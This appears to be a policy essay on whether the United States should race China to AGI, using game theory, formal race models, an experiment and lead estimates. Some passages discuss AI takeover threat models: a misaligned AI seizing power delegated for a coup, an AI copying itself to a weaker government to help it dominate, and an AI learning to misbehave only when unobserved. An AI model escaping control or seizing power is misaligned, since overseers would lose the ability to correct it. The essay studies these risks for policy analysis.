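Most of this argument depends on the regime having no serious competitors. Developing AGI first would leave it without any only if this gave it a decisive strategic advantage, and *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that it would.

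*Against racing to AGI* imagines AI advancing through numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate everyone even one level behind. Dominance may instead require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build. The paper cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly.

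A large lead may also be hard to gain. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, especially if the follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model. Spies can also steal the model. On a commonly used scale of five security levels, only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and most estimates put AI companies at level two or three. A country that feared domination could sabotage the leader's data centres.

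The best reply is that AI may soon do much of the research, which is also the reason behind Karnofsky's concern about small leads. Suppose a rival stays three months behind. If AI becomes twice as capable each year, by whatever measure, the leader's AI is only about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's. If it becomes twice as capable each month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable.

Theft would reduce this advantage a good deal. If the rival stole the leader's newest model once a month, the leader's AI would never be more than twice as good. But a thief gets the model without the chips needed to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. China could then run about an eleventh as many copies of a stolen model as America could. Anthropic says researchers also need computing power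 for the experiments that improve their methods, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms and then a durable lead. It thinks the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

This is a fairly strong argument that the United States could turn a small lead into a large one, but it also implies that China would find this harder. A Chinese company that moved ahead during an American pause would still have far fewer chips for running AI researchers, and the United States would still have its data centres when the pause ended. China's position would be much stronger if the pause lasted long enough for it to build its own advanced chips, or if the controls failed.

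Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. Some analysts think that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that there could be countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either view, because both depend on inventions that don't exist yet.

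*Against racing to AGI* makes another point, which applies even if progress becomes explosive. A country must control its most powerful AI to have a decisive strategic advantage, and a sudden acceleration that could put it far ahead would also leave it less time to ensure that control. This does not make a rival's haste any safer for other people, because they would suffer from its misaligned AI too. But it means that in some of the futures where China seems about to rule the world, its leaders would lose control of their AI and hold no power at all.

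### Who would rule if one's own side won?

People who want the United States to win usually imagine its constitutional government prevailing along with its technology. Rendall and colleagues warn about dictators at home in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner. They think his fear that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule was reasonable, but an American victory would not rule that out.

*AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The people most likely to use it for a coup are leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and according to the report this could happen even in established democracies. A president who orders soldiers to close the legislature needs many people to obey him, and a company director with no army needs even more help. With enough capable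 and obedient AI, a very small group might be able to seize power without that help.

This danger is probably smaller in the United States, which has courts, elections and a free press, than in a country where one party already controls the state. But those protections depend on human cooperation. A judge's ruling takes effect because officials carry it out. If AI systems replaced those officials, the ruling would take effect only if the systems obeyed it.

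Racing could make a domestic seizure of power more likely because it encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account. A government that rushed to build AGI in a single secret project would give control of it to a few people whom hardly anyone could check. Slower development gives legislators more time to decide who may command the AI, though a small group could still capture a slow project.

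### A human tyrant or misaligned AI?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power, leans towards thinking that it would be worse for a person to take over the world than for an AI to do so. He describes his essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusion.

Davidson first compares an average person with an average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still sometimes does. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than people do.

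But neither an average AI nor an average person would have seized the world. If an AI has taken over, its training has clearly failed in some way, though Davidson thinks the failure might be limited. Developers try to give AI good values and also to make it accept human control, and an AI could have learned good values without learning to accept control. It might then take power illegitimately and still do a good deal that people would value. A person who takes over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and may enjoy cruelty or want revenge, while an AI with strange aims would have no particular reason to want either, though Davidson acknowledges that a tyrant who is already secure and immensely rich has less to gain from mistreating people.

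Davidson also gives a strong reason to doubt his own conclusion. Future AI may learn mostly in automated environments that reward it for finishing tasks, with little training in kindness. Such an AI might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes this concern more serious. In January 2025, Davidson could describe existing AI systems as "really nice and ethical". In the attack eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents showed no malice, but little of the restraint his optimism depends on.

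One LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better. He also points out that many readers misread "might be" in the title as "will be".

Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion applies only partly to a Chinese victory. He compares an AI with an individual or small group that has seized control of the world. The Chinese Communist Party is a large organisation whose members disagree with one another, and it might lead in AI without trying to govern other countries. His argument also gives great weight to how well the winner would use the distant future. For people alive today, a tyrant who does not need them but leaves them alone is clearly better than an AI that kills them, even if the AI would later pursue interesting projects.

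### When obedience is the danger

A tyrant can use AI to rule only if it does what he wants, so alignment protects people from misaligned AI but exposes them to misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They also argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

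Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that whoever controls obedient AI will use it for tyranny. If alignment has a 60 per cent chance of success, the risk of misaligned AI is 40 per cent and the risk of tyranny is 12 per cent. If better research raised the chance of success to 90 per cent, the risk of misaligned AI would fall to 10 per cent and the risk of tyranny would rise to 18 per cent. The total risk would fall from 52 per cent to 28 per cent, so the research would be well worth doing. It would do harm overall only if tyranny were more than five times as bad as misaligned AI, which is conceivable if the ruler deliberately inflicted suffering on a vast scale.

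If researchers found that alignment was easy, fear of misaligned AI would become a weaker reason for caution, and who controlled the AI would matter more. Someone could then move towards the competition frame without becoming more hostile to China.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is unavoidable. Developers could in principle align AI in ways that do not make misuse easier, for example by training it to refuse to help anyone seize power. But whoever trains an AI can usually also train the refusal away, and if the AI refused so firmly that even its developers could not change it, they could not correct its mistakes either. The two philosophers therefore consider good governance essential, along with technical work that makes AI harder to manipulate and limits the damage it can do.

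Each danger can also increase the other. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI for a coup would have to trust it with the power he was seizing and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take that power for itself. Rendall and colleagues relay a related idea from Lukas Gloor, in which a misaligned AI sends copies of itself to a weaker government and promises to help it dominate the world. In such cases the leader's desire for power lets the AI escape control, so reducing either danger would also reduce the other.

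### The "triple risk" of a race

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues weigh three risks the United States would run if it provoked China into a race. It might lose, it might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI.

They explain the risk of losing mainly by pointing out that at most one side can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. But a country that does not race can also fall behind, so this risk counts against racing mainly if China would try to win only because the United States was racing. The objection therefore relies on the doubtful evidence about Chinese intentions.

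The risk of war is a clearer argument against racing. Competition would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A state could start a preventive war because it fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage, although Rendall and colleagues find this hard to imagine between nuclear powers as long as the rival's research looks harmless.

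They think losing control of AI "could be far worse" than losing the race or causing a war, because misaligned superintelligence could end human life. They do not assign probabilities to the three risks, but argue that it would be foolish to ignore a danger this large even if one thinks it will probably never happen. That is a good reason to take misaligned AI seriously, but it cannot show how much more weight misaligned AI deserves than a permanent tyranny, because people could make the same argument about tyranny.

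There is only poor evidence about whether misaligned AI or a permanent tyranny is more likely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI can seek power and fail to get it, so this is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. There is no comparable survey about a permanent tyranny imposed by a rival. A rival that took the lead would impose one only if its lead became decisive, it used that lead to rule other countries, and its rule lasted.

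If each of these steps had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that a rival's lead would end in permanent tyranny would be one in eight. At 90 per cent each, it would be nearly three in four. Suppose that a permanent tyranny is worth 0.1 and any other future led by the rival is worth 0.9. The average value of the rival's victory, v in the earlier model, is then 0.8 in the first case and about 0.32 in the second. That difference is enough to change the better strategy in the first row of the table from caution to racing. Two people with the same estimate of misalignment risk can therefore reasonably disagree, with one favouring racing because they think a lead would be decisive and permanent, and the other favouring caution because they doubt it.

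## Does each side have to race because the other might?

Two governments can agree that an AI race would be a disaster and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Whether that fear should make them race depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only it races, or only its rival races.

A government's decision whether to race depends on only two comparisons. It compares racing alone with joint restraint if it expects its rival to hold back, and falling behind with a race between the two if it expects its rival to race. Either option could be better in each comparison, so there are four possible games.

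| Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Hold back | Race | Stag hunt |
| Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| Hold back | Hold back | Restraint is always best |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint restraint to a race. (If they preferred the race, the game would be what game theorists call deadlock.) In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Restraint is like hunting the stag, because each side wants to hold back, but only if it trusts the other to do the same. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve.

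"They might race, so we must" is therefore a good argument only in a stag hunt. In chicken, a side that expects its rival to race has reason to hold back, so each side has a motive to convince the other that it will race no matter what. In the other two games, each side's best choice is the same whatever its rival does.

The same two rivals could be in any of these games, depending on the risks and on how bad defeat would be. The formula for the value of a strategy is (1 − m) × [1 − r(1 − v)], where m is the risk of catastrophe, r is the rival's chance of leading and v is the value of a future that the rival leads. Suppose, using invented numbers that are the same for both sides, that m is 5 per cent if both hold back and 25 per cent if only one races. A side that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of leading. If both race or both hold back, each has a 50 per cent chance.

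| Risk if both race | v | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Racing together | Falling behind | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Stag hunt |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 | Restraint is always best |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.28 | Chicken |

As defeat becomes less terrible, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt and then into a game in which nobody has a reason to race. Making the joint race more dangerous instead turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, where each side would still like to race alone. Both sides will hold back only if racing alone also becomes less attractive.

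The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose American officials think a Chinese victory would be worth 0.3, while Chinese officials think an American victory would be worth 0.55. With a 40 per cent risk from a joint race, the Americans race whatever they expect China to do. The Chinese would hold back if the Americans did, but because the Americans race, the Chinese race too. If even one side has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, the two won't both hold back, at least when each side chooses only once.

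### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these games to argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then change one payoff at a time.

| Reason for the change | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Racing together | Falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
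| None (the view of those who favour racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because alignment would remove only one of the dangers they see. Misuse, preventive war and the gradual loss of human influence would remain, and a series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse. A nuclear power that feared losing its weapons to an AI-guided first strike might also put them on hair-trigger alert. These are good reasons to dislike a joint race, but they don't change the game, because 1 is still better than 0.

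They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, and they conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. A government that saw even a 1 per cent chance of its rival racing would therefore do better to race.

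So the argument needs something more, and raising the payoff for joint restraint to 5 would supply it by making the game a stag hunt. If q is the chance that the rival races, racing is worth 3 − 2q and restraint is worth 5 − 5q, so restraint is better as long as q is below two thirds. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, not their size, and the size determines how confident a government must be that its rival will show restraint. If joint restraint were still worth 3 and racing alone were worth 2.9, the game would also be a stag hunt, but restraint would be better only if q were below about 9 per cent.

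A government also may not be able to count on joint restraint being worth 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify that value on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. Two governments that merely happen to hold back together get few of these benefits, because they have no shared safety research or agreed rules, and neither knows what the other will do next year. The 5 assumes a working agreement, which they lack. Penalties would be a more direct remedy. If a government expected sanctions that lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, restraint would again be better whenever q was below two thirds, even if joint restraint were still worth only 3. That would require some way to detect and punish a breach.

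Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a government's restraint changes what its rival does. Racing may convince the rival that it must race to defend itself. A government that holds back avoids this and can still try to deter the rival or offer it an agreement. If this is right, q is lower after restraint than after racing, a difference the tables leave out.

If the rival responds strongly enough to the government's choice, restraint is better even with the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the government races. Racing is then worth 2. Restraint is worth 3 − 3q, where q is now the chance that the rival races even if the government holds back, so restraint is better if q is below one third. The arguments that a joint race is dangerous and its prize doubtful make this condition easier to meet. With payoffs of 3, 3, 1 and 0,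 for example, q only needs to be below two thirds.

However, the rival has to see the restraint in time to change its plans, and it needs a reason to respond in kind. A rival that prefers racing alone to joint restraint will reciprocate only if it expects the contest to go on and fears provoking a race later. That fear would no longer hold it back in a final sprint that could settle the contest. The argument is therefore stronger while AGI seems years away than when both sides think they are weeks from it. There is also little direct evidence about how Beijing would respond to American restraint.

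Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a government should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government could be certain of that. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's domination. That possibility could change the game again. If a joint race were worth −1 instead of 1, a government whose rival was sure to race would do better to fall behind. The game would then be chicken if racing alone were worth 4, but if racing alone were worth less than joint restraint, neither government would have a reason to race.

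Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. They hold that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because the beliefs that seem to justify it also imply that it is extremely dangerous. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded. A system that powerful would be hard to control, and people who did control it might no longer need to answer to voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

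Their argument makes racing alone less attractive, because all three dangers threaten a country that races alone as well as two that race together. This is the change needed to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the belief that superintelligence brings domination also makes it worse to fall behind, so a government that expects its rival to race has more reason to race too. The argument is good for persuading two governments to stop together, but much weaker for persuading one to stop alone.

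### Who bears the risk?

The payoffs in these tables are guesses about how people value each outcome. Formal models derive the payoffs from assumptions about speed, safety and risk. Their results differ mainly because of different assumptions about who suffers when something goes wrong.

In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams give up safety for speed. Each team's score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

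When two teams know each other's abilities, the stronger team's safety level (s) depends only on its lead (d) and the enmity between the teams (e). The weaker team can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − d. It will accept defeat, with a payoff of s(1 − e), if that is at least as good as winning, which is true when s is no higher than d/e. The leader therefore chooses d/e, the highest safety level at which the weaker team won't try to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the risk rises to 90 per cent.

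Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity and, to their surprise, more information. In an example with two teams, enmity is 0.5 and each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither knows either team's ability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in the model, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know both abilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, which averages only one sixth. Average safety is then one third, and the risk is 67 per cent. The risk rises because a leader that knows its rival is close behind can be sure that a little more safety would lose it the race, whereas a team that knows neither ability would only make defeat somewhat more likely by adding safety.

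This result suggests that intelligence about a rival's progress could be dangerous in a close race. Tan similarly thinks reliable monitoring would calm a leader whose rival is far behind, but might lead a losing side to deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. The model's result does not show that rivals should avoid monitoring each other, however. The information in the model concerns how able the teams are, and a government that wants an agreement mainly needs to know whether its rival is complying.

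In 2019 The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues published another model, *To Regulate or Not*. In it, developers repeatedly choose between careful work and faster, unsafe work that may cause a setback or a reprimand. They tend to copy strategies that do well. If a developer can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win, but this conflicts with the public interest only when the risk is in a middle range. When setbacks are unlikely, society gains from the speed, and when they are very likely, developers are careful for their own sake. If supremacy is a long way off, society may gain from encouraging risk-taking under some conditions.

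These results mean that regulating AI development at every level of risk could do harm, and that the timescale matters as well as the danger. They are more useful for understanding ordinary commercial AI than superintelligence, because commercial developers who fear a setback to their own business have a private reason to be careful, and society can recover from their mistakes. Han, Pereira and colleagues report that their findings also hold when setbacks affect the whole group, but nobody in such a model can benefit from caution after extinction.

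In Tan's "suicide region" model, the risk of catastrophe cancels out when each side compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, the winner takes a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130. The follower can expect −200, because it faces the same risk and gets no prize. Leading is therefore better than following by 70. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −330 and −400, and the difference would still be 70.

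Tan calls this the suicide region because the leader deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, the region covers every prize between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

But if neither side deploys, both get 0, which is much better than the −130 a side gets by racing alone. If both race and have equal chances of leading, each can expect −165, which is still better than the −200 it gets by falling behind. If joint waiting is possible, the suicide region is therefore a stag hunt. The payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma only above that region, where the leader's expected payoff from deployment is positive.

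In Tan's model, the rival accelerates whatever happens, so the model leaves out the case where both sides wait. But Tan also assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, which gives two governments a reason to wait together.

He also shows how good intentions can make a race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70. Following is then worth −300 instead of −200, and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a saviour premium. Unlike the rest of the advantage, it grows the worse a catastrophe would be, so the developers who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to hurry. He thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their haste in roughly this way, though at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

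### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in practice. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round.

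Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which was far more than a player could earn in a round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so players could not know which round would be the last.

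The winner, but not the loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds, for example, faced a risk of 5, 30 or 45 per cent.

Participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The gap between the 10 per cent group and each of the others was about a third of a standard deviation, and was statistically significant in a direct comparison but not in the main regressions. It may partly reflect who took part, since the researchers added the 10 per cent group later and about 70 per cent of that group came from South Africa. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution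 at 90 per cent than at 60, but found practically no difference. People who took more risk in a separate gambling task were not more likely to choose unsafe development.

The rival's previous move was a much better predictor of players' choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development 45 per cent of the time, the rate would rise to about 66 per cent. In the pre-registered analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third for players who had just played safe themselves, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

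The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely, if anything, to play unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as causal. The finding that players responded to their rivals is more credible than the finding about position because it agrees with earlier experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

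At the highest level of risk, two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always played unsafe could expect only 6.8. If players could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs would make the race a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk was between about 13 and 51 per cent, and a stag hunt from there to about 92 per cent. By this measure, the groups at 60 and 90 per cent were playing a stag hunt, yet they chose unsafe development more than half the time.

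They had a reason to, however, because players could also cheat slightly. One unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who cheated once had only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. Small breaches are this tempting only because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. A small breach of an agreement gains a country much less if the country needs a large lead in AI to dominate others.

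The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often states would race. Its participants were strangers who played for a few pounds and could not talk to each other, make an agreement or consult advisers. The loser was also safe, whereas in a race to build AI, one side's misaligned system could kill everyone. A government that knew its rival's mistake could kill its own people might behave more cautiously, though if Tan is right, it might not.

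It is more useful as evidence about how races escalate. Players seem to have matched each other's unsafe choices even though they had no history of hostility or ideology to defend. That gives some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that both racing and restraint encourage rivals to do the same. But the players saw their rival's choice after every round, and governments rarely get such clear or rapid information about one another's AI projects.

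### Do the other racers want to slow down?

Karnofsky doubts that the AI race is a coordination problem. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says too many developers want to race, and he rejects the common picture in which every developer would like to slow down but has to keep up with the others. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may accept a chance of destroying the world in return for a chance of building the most successful business in history. These developers prefer a joint race to joint restraint, which game theorists call deadlock, so a promise that everyone else will slow down gives them no reason to do so.

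Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic left the race, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, because the investment and much of the talent would go to others. He compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where someone who tries to kill the tigers is not betraying a partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

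Karnofsky also considers withdrawing on the principle that one should act as one would want everyone in a similar position to act. This principle makes sense for littering, where most people face the same choice and think about it in much the same way. But he sees little or no correlation between his decision to leave the race and the decisions of people who do not share his worries, so he thinks his leaving would not be part of any general slowdown.

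Karnofsky has a conflict of interest. He works at Anthropic and his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded it, so he has a large financial stake in its success, and his argument implies that a worried person can work there without making the race much worse. Still, he doesn't use the argument to defend the race. He says the world is handling AGI about as badly as it could, and that if everyone thought as he does, they would probably pause AI development until someone could make a very strong case that it was safe to continue.

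His thought experiments show less than he suggests. In them, cautious people withdraw on their own, which might well change little even in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the other side carries on racing after one side stops. To show that there is no coordination problem, he needs to show that the others would refuse to slow down even if everyone had to. His evidence for this is his impression of the people involved. He knows the industry well, but outsiders cannot check his impression, and competitors have little reason to reveal what they would accept if a rival made a serious offer.

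Events in 2026 count somewhat against him. In September, the heads of the four biggest American AI companies publicly endorsed slower development, a position he had said many developers would not take. But an executive who loves racing and expects no agreement could have made the same statement, because endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit a company to one. A better test would be whether the companies supported a binding limit that cost all of them money. The endorsements also aren't evidence about developers in China, or about companies that might replace the current leaders if those slowed down.

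Karnofsky's argument is most useful for choosing a remedy. In a stag hunt, reassuring each side that the other will hold back may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side also needs to expect that cheating will leave it worse off. Reassurance and voluntary pledges will not stop a developer who prefers to race, so someone has to be able to compel that developer to hold back. Karnofsky accepts this and thinks high confidence in safety would require everyone to follow the same rules, with governments playing an important part.

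A government can impose rules on a reckless company within its borders but not on a reckless foreign state. Such a state matters more the closer it is to the frontier. The leaders could slow down for several months without losing their place to a state two years behind, even if it never agreed to anything. But if it were only weeks behind, its refusal to agree could make each of them afraid to slow down.

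## Can a lead be spent on safety?

A developer that has no agreement with its rivals can still slow down for as long as it stays ahead of them. This suggests a strategy of competing hard for a lead and then using it to be careful. The strategy can work only if the lead is long enough for the safety work and the leader actually slows down.

### Racing through a minefield

In 2022 Karnofsky compared the last stage of AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. A developer about to build extremely powerful AI might cause a global catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. The developer may also be unable to tell how dangerous its own system is, because training an AI not to misbehave can teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it.

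Karnofsky divides companies and governments into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes that the cautious ones together will always have enough power to stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or to keep that AI from causing a catastrophe. They would probably need powerful AI of their own to do this. Safe systems could repair security holes before a dangerous system exploited them, or help governments find reckless projects. Cautious developers therefore have to move fast enough that nobody can overpower them, without moving so fast that they cause a catastrophe themselves.

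A lead has to leave time for more than the leader's own safety work. If a developer six months ahead used all six months to make its AI safe, a careless rival could deploy a dangerous system the following week. The leader's caution would then protect people only if its AI could limit the damage, which is easier if part of the lead remains.

Karnofsky thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers could skip the extra work. If the dangerous system took 20 months and the safe one took 22, a careful developer would need a lead of only two months, but it would need it over every careless rival. If ten developers decided independently and each was 90 per cent likely to make the extra effort, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did not.

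In cybersecurity, a lead has already improved safety somewhat. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic reports that Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, anyone could download a model that turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for about $1,000 each, if the repairs were public but had not yet reached users. The delay gave defenders several months to fix flaws before attackers had such a tool. But Anthropic held back only the model's release, so we can learn little from this episode about the dangers of building a misaligned system.

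### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead depends on keeping computing power from China. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through restricted chips and distillation, so it expects the lead to grow if governments cut off both.

American export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. A lack of capital also holds Chinese laboratories back, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony for a House committee.

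The controls have large gaps. American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic wants the government to close this loophole, spend more on enforcement against smuggling, and help American laboratories share information about covert distillation. It also wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen America's lead to as much as nine months.

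Anthropic also claims that a close race discourages safety. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible and agrees with the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a larger lead lets the leader be safer.

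A national lead does not reduce competition between American companies. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the few laboratories at the frontier, all American, could be as close to one another as they are now and have the same reasons to hurry. A large lead over China would help mainly by making it easier for the American government to slow them all down together.

Anthropic does not say how much of the lead to give up for safety. In its favourable scenario, the lead keeps growing, deters aggression and gives the United States leverage over China. A slowdown would shrink the lead, so the United States would lose some of these benefits in exchange for the extra time.

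### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually measure the lead as the time since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and by between four and fourteen months throughout. Anthropic's target is therefore about two to three times the average lead.

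Epoch AI also reports a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026, regardless of their country of origin. This gap indicates how soon anyone can download a new capability, which matters more for misuse than for competition between governments. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index. It finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points would normally take almost seven months. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how one converts scores into time.

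The measured size of a lead also depends on the tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's published results suggested about two. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on a widely used public science test, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on a software test that CAISI had kept private. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's technical paper puts the model three to six months behind.

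*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers may train on material that resembles public tests, which would explain much of the discrepancy. But the analysis also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

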